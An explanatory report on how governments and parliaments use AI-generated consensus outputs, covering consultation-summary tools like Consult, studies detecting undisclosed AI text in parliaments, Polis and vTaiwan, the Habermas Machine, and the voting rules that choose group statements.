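# AI-generated consensus outputs in government decisions and deliberation

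## What a consensus output is and where governments use one

A consensus output is a machine-written text that states, or that readers take to state, what a group of people, a body of evidence or several AI models agree on. Governments and legislatures mostly encounter these texts as summaries. They are written by language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write, classify and summarise in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

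In a hypothetical case, a transport minister asks the public about a lower speed limit in towns and receives nine thousand submissions. An official feeds them to a language model, which produces a two-page summary saying that most respondents support the lower limit, many worry about bus timetables, and some want exemptions for through roads. The minister reads nothing else before settling the policy. Nobody appears to have documented a minister or committee working from such a summary alone, but governments already use parts of this process. The UK government has a tool, Consult, that sorts consultation responses into themes, and Canada's government used language models to process the replies to its consultation on a national AI strategy.

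The quality of the two pages depends first on their fidelity, which is how closely an output reports the views in its source material, in the right proportions and without additions. "Most" could mean 51% of respondents or 90%. The worry about buses could come from four hundred passengers, or from one bus company whose letter four hundred people copied. The minister cannot tell without checking the submissions.

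### Theme summaries, group statements and a model's own answer

The minister's two pages are a theme summary, a consensus output that a model makes by sorting many submissions into themes and describing each theme. The submissions exist, so anyone with enough time can check the summary against them.

The model writes a group statement, by contrast, so that the members of a group will endorse it, and the statement succeeds if they do. It may well contain sentences that no member wrote or would have written alone, because a compromise that all the members can endorse is often not the first choice of any of them.

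People also ask a model what experts think or what the evidence shows. The model answers from what it learned in training, sometimes supplemented by a web search. The answer isn't based on a fixed set of submissions, and there is no group to confirm or reject it, so a reader who doubts it has to research the question themselves.

The sentence "there is broad agreement on a lower limit" could appear in all of these texts with a different meaning in each, and the wording alone would not show which was meant. In a theme summary, it is a claim about the people who wrote in, who are rarely a fair sample of the public. In a group statement, it is a claim about what the participants will sign. In a model's own answer, it could be a claim about traffic researchers, published studies, or whatever the training text happened to contain.

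Politicians already quote AI models' opinions in legislative debate. On 2 June 2026, a member of Canada's House of Commons photographed a Conservative motion on the economy, asked an AI "What do you think of this motion?" and read out the reply. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, the reply described the motion as "built for maximum rhetorical punch, not factual or analytical strength", and the member asked a parliamentary secretary whether AI had got it right this time. In another intervention that day, the member said the idea may have come from boredom with the Conservatives' rhetoric (openparliament.ca, 2026). The model gave an opinion and cited no experts or studies, so its reply works as a consensus output only if listeners consider the AI neutral. The member expected some of them not to, joking that the Conservatives would call it "our woke Liberal AI". Min (2026), in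 *Politicians are letting AI write speeches and laws without telling voters*, reported that Sweden's prime minister had also asked chatbots for a "second opinion".

### Where an output can enter a public decision

In the textbook order, officials gather evidence, the public body consults, the people responsible deliberate, somebody decides, and the body publishes its reasons. Real decisions skip steps and return to earlier ones, but the order still shows where a machine-written text can enter the process. COSAC's *45th Bi-annual Report* is the most detailed source on what parliaments do at each stage. COSAC is the conference of the EU affairs committees of the national parliaments, and 36 parliaments and chambers answered its questions about AI in early 2026.

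A researcher gathering evidence can now ask a model what twenty papers agree on instead of reading them all. Sixteen parliamentary chambers told COSAC that they use AI tools for research or information retrieval.

A consultation is a public body's formal request for views before it decides, and it is where theme summaries are most naturally used. No chamber in the EU survey reported using AI to manage letters from citizens. That finding is limited because the chambers answered for their institutions and ministries run many consultations themselves. In the UK, which the survey did not cover, PoliticsHome reported a pilot in which some MPs use Copilot to summarise reports and correspondence. The Labour MP Mike Reader, who receives more than 500 emails a week, told the site that many MPs use tools like ChatGPT every day to draft letters and speeches.

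Deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who must decide together and may change their minds. They can use a group statement as a draft compromise, or work from a summary of the bill or the amendments under consideration. Five chambers use AI to analyse legislative proposals. Both French chambers use it to sort and classify amendments, and the Italian Senate's GEM program processes them semi-automatically. Grouping two amendments involves judging that they propose much the same thing.

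A consensus output is usually included in the briefing before the decision. The Italian Senate told COSAC that parliamentary decisions cannot be delegated to machines. Such a rule ensures that humans vote, but it does not change the briefing they receive.

In its published reasons, a public body explains what it heard and why it chose as it did. Eighteen parliamentary chambers named drafting or summarising documents as a purpose of their AI tools, making it the most common purpose on COSAC's list. The published reasons can repeat a consultation summary almost word for word. If the model wrote "most" in that summary where "some" was right, the error becomes part of the official account of what the public wanted.

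COSAC's counts are slightly unreliable because some replies evidently describe plans rather than current use. The Czech lower house, for example, is counted among the chambers using AI for drafting and for research, although it also answered that it had adopted no tool and was still considering one. Of the 33 chambers that answered, 24 reported saving time in drafting or research, and 26 named accuracy or reliability as a main challenge. The Spanish parliament added that people must supervise AI summaries to correct hallucinations (content the model has made up).

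Even an accurate output can affect its readers in four ways relevant to this report. Anchoring occurs when the first figure or position people see pulls their later judgments towards it, even if it carries no information. Framing occurs when wording, order or emphasis changes readers' judgments while the reported facts stay the same. Over-reliance means following a machine's output more often than its accuracy on the task warrants. Displacement occurs when an output replaces the research, consultation or debate it should support.

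### How many parliaments use AI

The available figures on scale measure use and writing. They do not show that a machine-written text influenced any decision.

The broadest figure is that some 88% of parliaments now report using AI, according to preliminary data from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The figure appears in IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), the summary of a May meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments, and comes from the survey for the World e-Parliament Report 2026. Chungong (2025), the IPU's secretary general, told parliaments in the survey invitation that the report would be published in October 2026, but in early December there was no sign of a published edition. The preliminary data do not include the number of respondents or a breakdown by task. The last full edition, IPU's *World e-Parliament Report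 2024* (2024), drew on answers from 115 parliaments or chambers in 86 countries.

According to COSAC's lists, 27 of its 36 respondents (75%) had at least one AI tool, but these tools have a wide range of uses. They include speech-to-text transcription, meeting scheduling in the Polish Sejm, and software that monitors the Dutch upper house's network for anomalies, none of which produces a consensus output.

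Official surveys can also miss AI use by members and staff on their own accounts. The IPU's summary of the Rome meeting describes much AI use in parliaments as "informal, undeclared and ungoverned", and participants raised the problem of MPs buying AI tools with their parliamentary allowances.

### Undisclosed AI text in Sweden and the UK

Finding undeclared use means examining the texts themselves. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to look for it in motions in the Swedish Riksdag and written statements at Westminster. They used a classifier because, in earlier studies they cite, people typically recognised machine-written text 50 to 55% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

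This required human and machine texts on the same subjects. They took 1,400 texts per country from before chatbots were widely used and had Google's Gemini summarize each one. In a fresh session, a model then wrote a full text from the summary alone, much as a busy member might start from a few key points. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, and Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each wrote some of the British ones.

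The classifier looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words, gives each a weight, and adds up a score:

s = α + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here each f is the value of one word or pair in the text, w is its weight, and α is a constant. A score of zero or more means "machine". Every weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ is the number of times the word or pair appears in the machine texts and c₀ is the number of times it appears in the human ones. The starting weight is therefore +1 for a phrase that appears only in machine texts and −1 for one that appears only in human texts. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes.

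The method is simple enough that anyone can see why a text scored as it did. One machine-written British passage scored about 13.6. Human drafters tend to write "UK" where the models write "United Kingdom", and swapping that one term lowered the score to 8.8. A handful of other synonyms lowered it to 2.94, still on the machine side. The score fell just below zero only after the researchers asked Gemini to make the passage sound more human. The method combines many small signals, unlike the "ChatGPT Bingo" played in Reader's office, where staff listen for openings such as "I rise to speak in support of".

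The classifier correctly labelled 95% of the English paragraphs and 97% of the Swedish paragraphs held back from training. The team then ran it on 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions dating from 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text first as a whole and then paragraph by paragraph. In the second scoring, they counted a text if the classifier was highly confident that at least one paragraph was machine-written.

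| UK, calendar year | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Sweden, session | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

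The earliest figure for each country indicates how often the classifier is wrong, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and practically everything flagged before then is a false alarm. Scoring whole texts produced one false alarm per country. Scoring paragraphs produced more, and if that error rate held steady, false alarms account for roughly two of the 15 percentage points in the British figure and one of the nine in the Swedish figure. The error rate may have changed slightly, since the British paragraph figure rose by a point in 2022, a year that was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared. Chance or a drift in official prose can evidently move the figure that much, but neither seems likely to explain a rise to 15%.

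The Swedish and British figures are hard to compare. Sweden has the higher share of whole texts and the UK the higher share of paragraphs, but Suvanto and colleagues caution that the languages differ, as do the models' abilities in them. The documents also differ, since Swedish motions come from members of parliament, whereas written statements at Westminster are mostly announcements by ministers. The British share therefore probably reflects government departments more than backbenchers. Chalmers University of Technology put the Swedish count at about 300 of some 3,000 motions, and Edinburgh Napier University put the British count at 243 of around 4,200 texts over the whole period.

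None of the texts disclosed any use of AI. The researchers searched them for terms such as "ChatGPT", "Copilot" and "language model" and checked every hit by hand. Few rules would have forced disclosure, although Chile's Chamber of Deputies now requires a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement on every institutional document (Rey, 2026, *From Shadow to Institutional AI*).

The classifier learned from the output of current models, but a member writing in 2023 had older ones. It labels every text as human or machine, although many real drafts are a mixture, and it cannot measure how much of a text a model wrote. It also cannot show what the member used the model for, so a member who settled on a position in the ordinary way and had a chatbot write it up looks the same as one who took the position from the chatbot.

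### The Economist's estimates for spoken debate

Suvanto and colleagues excluded speeches because transcripts keep traces of spontaneous talk that are hard to reproduce in training data. The Economist analysed speeches in September 2026 using Pangram, an AI detector. It estimated that about one word in ten in British parliamentary debates was AI-generated, according to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian translation of the article. The estimate for Canada's House of Commons was about a fifth. Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, adds that Australia's share was level with Canada's and that the House of Lords had a higher share than the British Commons. The Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), put the Canadian figure more cautiously at "as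 much as 20 per cent".

These shares count words, while the Swedish and British study counted documents, so the figures of one word in ten and 15% of statements cannot be compared directly. Smith, who covers the Canadian parliament from its press gallery, at first found the Canadian figure high. Detectors make mistakes, and Canadian members read out so many talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants that their language is formulaic even without AI. On reflection, Smith thought it would be fitting if the people who write those scripts had passed the job on to AI. In that case, a member might read out AI-generated text without knowing it.

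In a BNN Bloomberg report, Canadian members of Parliament gave varying accounts of their own AI use. Conservative Sandra Cobena thinks everyone is using it. Some members denied using it for what they say in the House, and others called it useful for research. Research is the use closest to a consensus output, but it is hard to detect. If a member asks a model what the evidence shows and then makes the case in their own words, a detector like Pangram has little to flag.

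## How a group statement is generated and chosen

Software that produces a group statement has to find wording that people on opposing sides can accept. Polis, an open-source platform from 2012, searches for that wording among sentences the participants typed. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine has a language model write new text and then predict who would accept it. Both systems have many candidates and need a rule for choosing among them, and sensible rules can give opposite results.

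### How Polis finds agreement across camps

A convener, often a public body, opens a Polis conversation with a question and some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, of up to 140 characters, and click agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own but cannot reply to anyone else's. Gilbert and Iosad (2026) point out in *What if the public could speak more than once every five years?* that this leaves no argument to win. Someone who dislikes a statement can only write a better one and see whether others agree with it.

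The votes form a large table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Polis compresses the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together, then divides the map into between two and five groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member would agree with a given statement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, written by the makers of Polis, explains the estimate:

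(number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

A statement without votes therefore starts at one half. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates together and ranks statements by the result.

Suppose 98 drivers and 18 cyclists vote on statements about a town's speed limit. The first statement has the support of 89 drivers but only 3 cyclists, so its score is 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18. The second has the support of 59 drivers and 11 cyclists, so its score is 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Polis ranks the second statement higher because a majority of each group supports it, even though the first has more support overall (79% of voters compared with 60%).

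No language model is involved in this process, and every sentence in the result comes from a person. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with complete voting records and found that the result still depends on decisions by the platform's developers and the convener. The software always looks for at least two groups, so it divides even a public that mostly agrees. It also starts each calculation from the previous one, which makes the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct, but the consensus score multiplies across groups, so a different grouping can produce a different consensus.

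In conversations without a fixed list of statements, the median participant voted on 15% of those available, and the software chose which ones. Its formula gives more weight to statements that people have already agreed with. After ten votes, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one with ten disagreements. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. Conveners wrote a median of 23 opening statements, and in about half the conversations they had to approve each new statement before anyone else could vote on it. Across the whole collection, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, although a few very large conversations raise that figure.

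### Taiwan's consultation on Uber

Gelauff lists government users of Polis in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and the US, but the best-known case is Taiwan. In 2014 students occupied the parliament to protest a trade deal, and civic-minded programmers broadcast the occupation. That December a government minister, Jaclyn Tsai, went to one of the programmers' hackathons and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. The volunteers built vTaiwan. According to the 2016 article *vTaiwan*, the process began with a Polis survey. Officials and scholars then responded to the results in a broadcast meeting, and interested parties met in person. Finally, the government either committed to the points of consensus or explained, point by point, why it could not yet adopt them.

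In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan took up UberX, a service in which private drivers carry passengers for a fare. According to vTaiwan's project page, more than 4,000 people took part in a four-week survey and set the agenda for the meeting that followed. A Chinese-language analysis of the results, *uberX 載客意見徵集分析報告*, found that Uber's supporters and opponents both welcomed the sharing economy, wanted the law to keep up with technology, and put safety first.

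None of those points settles whether Uber may operate. The government made much more specific commitments after the meetings. High-end taxis booked by app could operate freely if they did not charge less than existing meter fares, and taxis no longer had to be yellow. Apps had to show the driver's identity, an estimated fare and customer ratings, and every ride had to be reported for tax. The meetings produced these terms, and the survey probably helped by showing both camps where they already agreed.

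Gilbert and Iosad write that the government passed matching legislation. But the dispute with Uber continued. Focus Taiwan's *No compromise reached in 'Uber Clause' consultations* (2019) reported that the transport ministry and the company failed in April 2019 to agree on a rule that would prohibit Uber's operating model. Uber later announced that it would move to the government's "Multi Purpose Taxi" scheme, and said this was the second time it had changed its model under the government's guidance.

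By February 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and by its own count 80% led to decisive government action. It has not shaped a major decision since about then. Drawing on interviews with its creators, Gilbert and Iosad blame a fiddly process, fading public interest and, above all, the lack of any requirement for the government to act on the results. Tsai had offered at the hackathon to treat the results as binding, but the offer did not become a lasting obligation.

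### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Polis can only surface statements that someone has typed, and a group may need a compromise that nobody has thought of. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues used language models to draft group statements instead. They named their system after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Later research on machine-written group statements often uses the system as a baseline.

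The procedure for one question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a short paragraph, 65 words on average, giving a position and usually the reasons for it.
2. A language model takes in all the paragraphs and writes a batch of candidate statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts from each person's paragraph how that person would rank the candidates.
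4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winners. The members then rank these themselves.
5. Members privately criticise the statement that came top. The system drafts and selects again with the criticisms added, and the group ranks the new versions.

At the end, each participant chooses between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The participants never talk to each other, and they know that an algorithm wrote the statements.

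Both the simulated election and the real one use the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement wins if it beats each of the others by majority. If the results form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method compares the strength of the wins to find a winner. Near-identical statements do not split the vote, which matters because a language model asked for 32 drafts will write many that differ by a few words.

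The second model learned to predict people's rankings from those that earlier participants had given. It was small and already dated in 2024, but it did this better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model working from instructions alone. Both models are now old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. A more durable finding, from tests that removed parts of the system in turn, is that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement. It is reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. An official who only asks a chatbot for a statement that everyone can accept gets a draft that hasn't been through such an election.

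### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The margin is modest, and professional mediators might do better, particularly if they could talk to the group.

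The criticism stage helped. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the revised statement over the initial one 64 to 68% of the time. To test whether they preferred it only because they had put work into it, the team ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system used them for only some of the new statements. The groups ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

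Opinions within the groups also converged. The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their agreement did not change.

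It isn't clear that the AI caused this convergence, though. In an exploratory analysis, similar convergence appeared in the rounds that the human mediator won, so any mediator who hears each side privately and proposes a text may have this effect. Participants also said their view had not changed after 60.3% of rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%.

A system built to win endorsement could do so by ignoring the minority view. To check for this, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". They then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinion would produce each statement's position. On average, the minority made up 29% of its group and had a matching weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the criticisms, its weight rose to 0.36.

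This measure shows where a statement falls between yes and no, but a statement can have the right position and still leave out the minority's reasons. Outside raters found no difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority view, but they thought the machine captured the majority's view better. People's own opinions also moved towards the majority overall. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%.

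The last test came closest to a public process. The Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to reflect the UK population. In April and May 2023, they met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose much as it had in the earlier tests. On five questions, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence was weaker for the minimum wage, net zero and encouraging national pride, and views on Brexit did not move. The team found no sign that a slant in the machine's statements explained these shifts.

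Unlike a real citizens' assembly, this one did not hear from experts first. The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so it can give a badly informed group a badly informed statement that the group fully endorses. Tessler and colleagues also accept that people may question whether agreement is the right goal.

### Larger groups and public bodies

A consultation can draw thousands of people, while these groups had at most five or so members. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose scaling up in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement within clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much harder if a model merged a thousand opinions at once. The researchers have yet to show that this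 works. They warn that optimising for endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that it is already hard to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions is partly based on opinions the model made up.

*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time people have to read, write and come back, with a design in which AI representatives deliberate on the participants' behalf.

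Washington, D.C., used DELiberationIO, a platform from Stanford and MIT researchers, at a public session on the city's use of AI in July 2025, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025). Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, described an AI moderator that writes a consensus statement and the questions for the next round, and said it led groups to overwhelmingly positive final petitions. Pei did not tie that result to the D.C. session, so the case is clearer evidence that a city tried the platform than that it acted on an AI-written group statement. The city's technology office drew the broad conclusion that citizens want AI to help them deal with the government.

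The MJ's *democracy tech people power* reported that the Waves project in England planned trials with Camden council on adult social care and with South Staffordshire on its next local plan. One of the project's partners is Remesh, a platform that, like Polis, groups participants by their reactions to short statements.

### Why the choice of rule is political

Suppose five residents, the fifth of whom drives a bus, score two statements about the town speed limit from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statement A supports a lower limit on every street, while Statement B supports one near schools, after a check of the bus timetables.

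| | Four residents, each | Bus driver | Average | Lowest score | Product of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 | 2,401 |
| Statement B | 5 | 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 2,500 |

A has the higher average score and wins a majority vote by four to one. B wins under the worst-off rule, which picks the option that does best for the least satisfied person, and wins narrowly if the scores are multiplied. A council could truthfully announce that four in five residents strongly support A, or that nobody objects to B.

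The scores don't determine which rule is right. Choosing A lets four people's enthusiasm outweigh one person's strong objection, while choosing B gives up much of that enthusiasm for a text the bus driver can accept. Political communities often argue about this trade-off, but here whoever configures the software decides it, quite possibly before the residents have written anything.

Each rule also has a weakness. Averaging treats one person's 7 as equal to another's and rewards people who exaggerate. Tessler and colleagues give this as a reason to use rankings, but rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so the driver's 1 for statement A would count the same as a 3. Under the worst-off rule, one person can block almost anything. If one of the four residents scored B at 1 to protect A, B would lose its advantage.

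The product is a compromise between the average and the worst-off rule, and a small change in one score can change the winner. If the driver scored A at 2 instead of 1, A's product would double to 4,802 and A would win, although B would still win under the worst-off rule. The product also depends on the numbering of the boxes. If the same seven boxes ran from 0 to 6, A's product would be zero and B's would be 768.

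These rules are all in use. With only two candidates the Schulze method amounts to a majority vote, so the Habermas Machine would choose A if it predicted the residents' rankings correctly. The driver could still object in the criticism round and hope that the next drafts moved towards B. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, worked with scores, and its developers tried both the average and the worst-off rule. Polis multiplies, but across groups of voters. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) applies the worst-off rule to population groups by giving each response the lowest level of agreement it has in any of them:

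b = min(a₁, a₂, …, a_N)

Here a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees, and so on. One person can no longer block a text under this version. The result depends on how the groups are drawn, and a bus driver grouped with a thousand motorists would hardly affect it.

The web page *UberX 自用車載客* lets visitors pick out representative comments from the 197 in Taiwan's Uber survey, using any of eleven voting rules. Participants appear to notice differences between methods. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) in which people felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

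### What researchers can guarantee

A public body could also publish several statements, each representing part of the public. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for doing this in *Generative Social Choice* and proved that it is fair. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, normally assumes a fixed list of options. Fish and colleagues extended it to every statement that a language model could write.

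Balanced justified representation is a guarantee about a list of k statements for n people, with each statement matched to an equal share of the people, n/k. With 100 people and five statements, the share is 20. The guarantee fails if at least 20 people would all score some possible statement at or above a certain level, but each of them has been matched to a statement they score below that level. The method builds the list one statement at a time. It finds a statement that a large enough group would rate highly, sets aside the people that statement represents, and repeats the search among the rest.

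The promise is met as soon as one member of a group has a good enough match, even if the others do not. A group smaller than n/k has no claim. If the five residents were to publish two statements, n/k would be 2.5, so a group would need at least three members to have a claim, and the bus driver alone would have none.

The proof also assumes a language model that predicts exactly how much each person would like any statement and always finds the best statement for a given group. No real model does either, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on people. They used it to generate five statements on abortion policy from the views of 100 US residents, then asked 100 other residents how well the statement matched to them captured their view. In the second group, 84 said "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

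Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, dropped the assumption that the model is perfect and proved that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. A group must then be somewhat larger, or its preferred statement must be better by a wider margin, before it has a valid complaint. The method can run without an estimate of the errors, but a public body would have to measure them to know how much of the guarantee remains.

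They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would represent everybody but mislead the reader about how many people hold each opinion. Their rule gives the majority opinion nine tenths of the space. In tests on drug reviews and a Polis discussion of city improvements, their system outperformed four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality.

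The theory offers weaker guarantees of fairness for a single text. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement a word or so at a time. A language model scores every possible continuation on behalf of each participant, based on that participant's opinion. Their proof of fairness applies to a lottery over finished statements. If the lottery's probabilities maximise the product of the participants' expected scores, no group could do better by allocating its proportional share of the probability itself.

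With the five residents' scores, this lottery would choose A about 57% of the time and B about 43%. The expected score would be 6.1 for each of the four and 2.3 for the driver. Acting alone, the driver would control a fifth of the probability and could expect only 0.8, a fifth of B's score of 4. The other four would control four fifths and could expect 5.6, four fifths of 7, so neither side gains by leaving. The result is sound, but it would be strange for a ministry to choose its account of public opinion by lottery, and the driver would still get A more than half the time.

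To produce a single statement, Blair and Larson use the worst-off rule, searching for the text that best suits the least satisfied participant. They have no guarantee for this case, but they tested it on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They scored each text by how unlikely it was according to the model that stood in for the least satisfied person, so lower scores are better. Their best search averaged 2.87, compared with 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine and 9.67 for a version built on the same newer model as their own. The comparison favours their method because the search optimised the same measure used to score it. They also suggest that the original may have done badly partly because a different model wrote its statements.

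All of these systems rely on predictions of what people would accept. Blair and Larson checked their predictions against the ratings of 42 people, who had each rated five statements on abortion. They describe the correlation as "still somewhat low" even when the model had a person's full opinion. The correlation was even lower when they shortened the opinions, which suggests that predictions would be better for people who write more.

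## How consultation responses are summarised, and how accurately

The quality of a theme summary, unlike that of a group statement, depends on how accurately it reflects what people wrote. A summary can omit a view, give it the wrong weight, attribute it to the wrong people or include something nobody wrote, and a single accuracy score can hide any of these errors.

The UK government has published several tests of its tool, Consult. The Incubator for AI, a technical team inside the government, built it to replace manual analysis that can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator's *Consult*. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, which was about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The consultation closed in February 2025 with 2,207 responses.

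### From raw responses to a summary

The Scottish Government explains in *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* that officials first cleaned the responses by withholding names, business names and respondents' links to the industry, and by removing identifying details from the free-text answers. Consult therefore sorted many answers without any indication of whether a clinic or a beauty salon had written them.

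Consult then proposes themes for each question. It groups similar answers from the whole set, produces a long list of themes and condenses it. Analysts working by hand usually build their list from a subset of the responses.

Officials edit the list of themes before the tool uses it. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how four Scottish reviewers merged, split and renamed themes over several rounds. They split one theme about all legally protected characteristics into a theme for each. They also kept some less common themes that they thought mattered for the policy. The final list therefore reflects what officials needed to know as well as what people wrote. The reviewers found the work exhausting, and afterwards thought they should have changed less.

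Next, a language model assigns each answer to one or more themes. In Scotland, six reviewers divided the answers among themselves and checked every one, adding or removing themes with tickboxes. The median check took 23 seconds.

The software then counts the themes, and people write the report. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, published a summary that listed the top themes for each open question with percentages. For example, 19% of the 361 people who wrote in their own priority mentioned nationalisation.

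Such percentages look more exact than they are. The Department for Transport, which has its own tool, advises staff to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt". The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) explains that people choose whether to respond and that analysts make mistakes when they sort answers. The recommended wording avoids false precision, but "dominant" is as vague as "most".

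### Precision, recall and the F1 score

The tests of Consult compare the themes that the tool assigned to an answer with those that a human reviewer settled on. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here are two invented answers to a consultation on a lower speed limit:

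| Tool's themes | Reviewer's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus timetables, road safety | Bus timetables, road safety, delivery costs | 2/2 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| Bus timetables, enforcement | Bus timetables | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0.67 |

The tool's overall score is the average across answers, here 0.73. Answers to which neither side assigned a theme drop out of the calculation.

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. If a tool assigned all ten available themes to an answer that contained only one, its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.1. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.55, but the F1 score is only 0.18.

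F1 is also stricter than raw agreement, which counts the boxes that both the tool and the reviewer left blank as well as those both ticked. The Department for Transport reports raw agreement above 92% for its tool. If there were 15 themes and each answer contained one, a tool that never ticked anything would reach 93% raw agreement but have an F1 score of zero. The department's tool performed far better than such a tool would, and it also scored well on a measure that corrects for chance agreement.

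### How Consult compares with human reviewers

Makinson and colleagues reported an average F1 score of 0.76 for Consult in Scotland, where reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of answers. The Incubator for AI later tested Consult on the Water Commission's call for evidence and on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. The UK government published the scores for the water test in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, and the Incubator published those for the benefits test in *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

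| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The last column matters because people often disagree about the themes of the same answer. In the benefits test, pairs of reviewers chose identical themes only 65% of the time. In an earlier, unpublished test of Consult, the figure was 62%, and the two reviewers' F1 score against each other was 0.81. Some of this disagreement comes from reasonable differences of interpretation and some from carelessness. The Scottish reviewers admitted they had sometimes overlooked a theme already on the list. No tool could score 1 against such inconsistent judgments, and Consult's scores are within the range of human reviewers' scores.

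The claim that Consult does better than people is weaker, because reviewers in the Scottish and benefits tests started from Consult's answers and changed what they thought was wrong. An unsure reviewer will probably leave an answer in place, which raises the tool's score. The Department for Transport's own tool scored 0.75 when researchers had sorted the responses without seeing its work, and 0.93 when they corrected its output. Those two tests covered different questions, so the procedure may not explain the whole gap, but Consult's 0.76 in Scotland is probably higher than it would have been against officials working from scratch.

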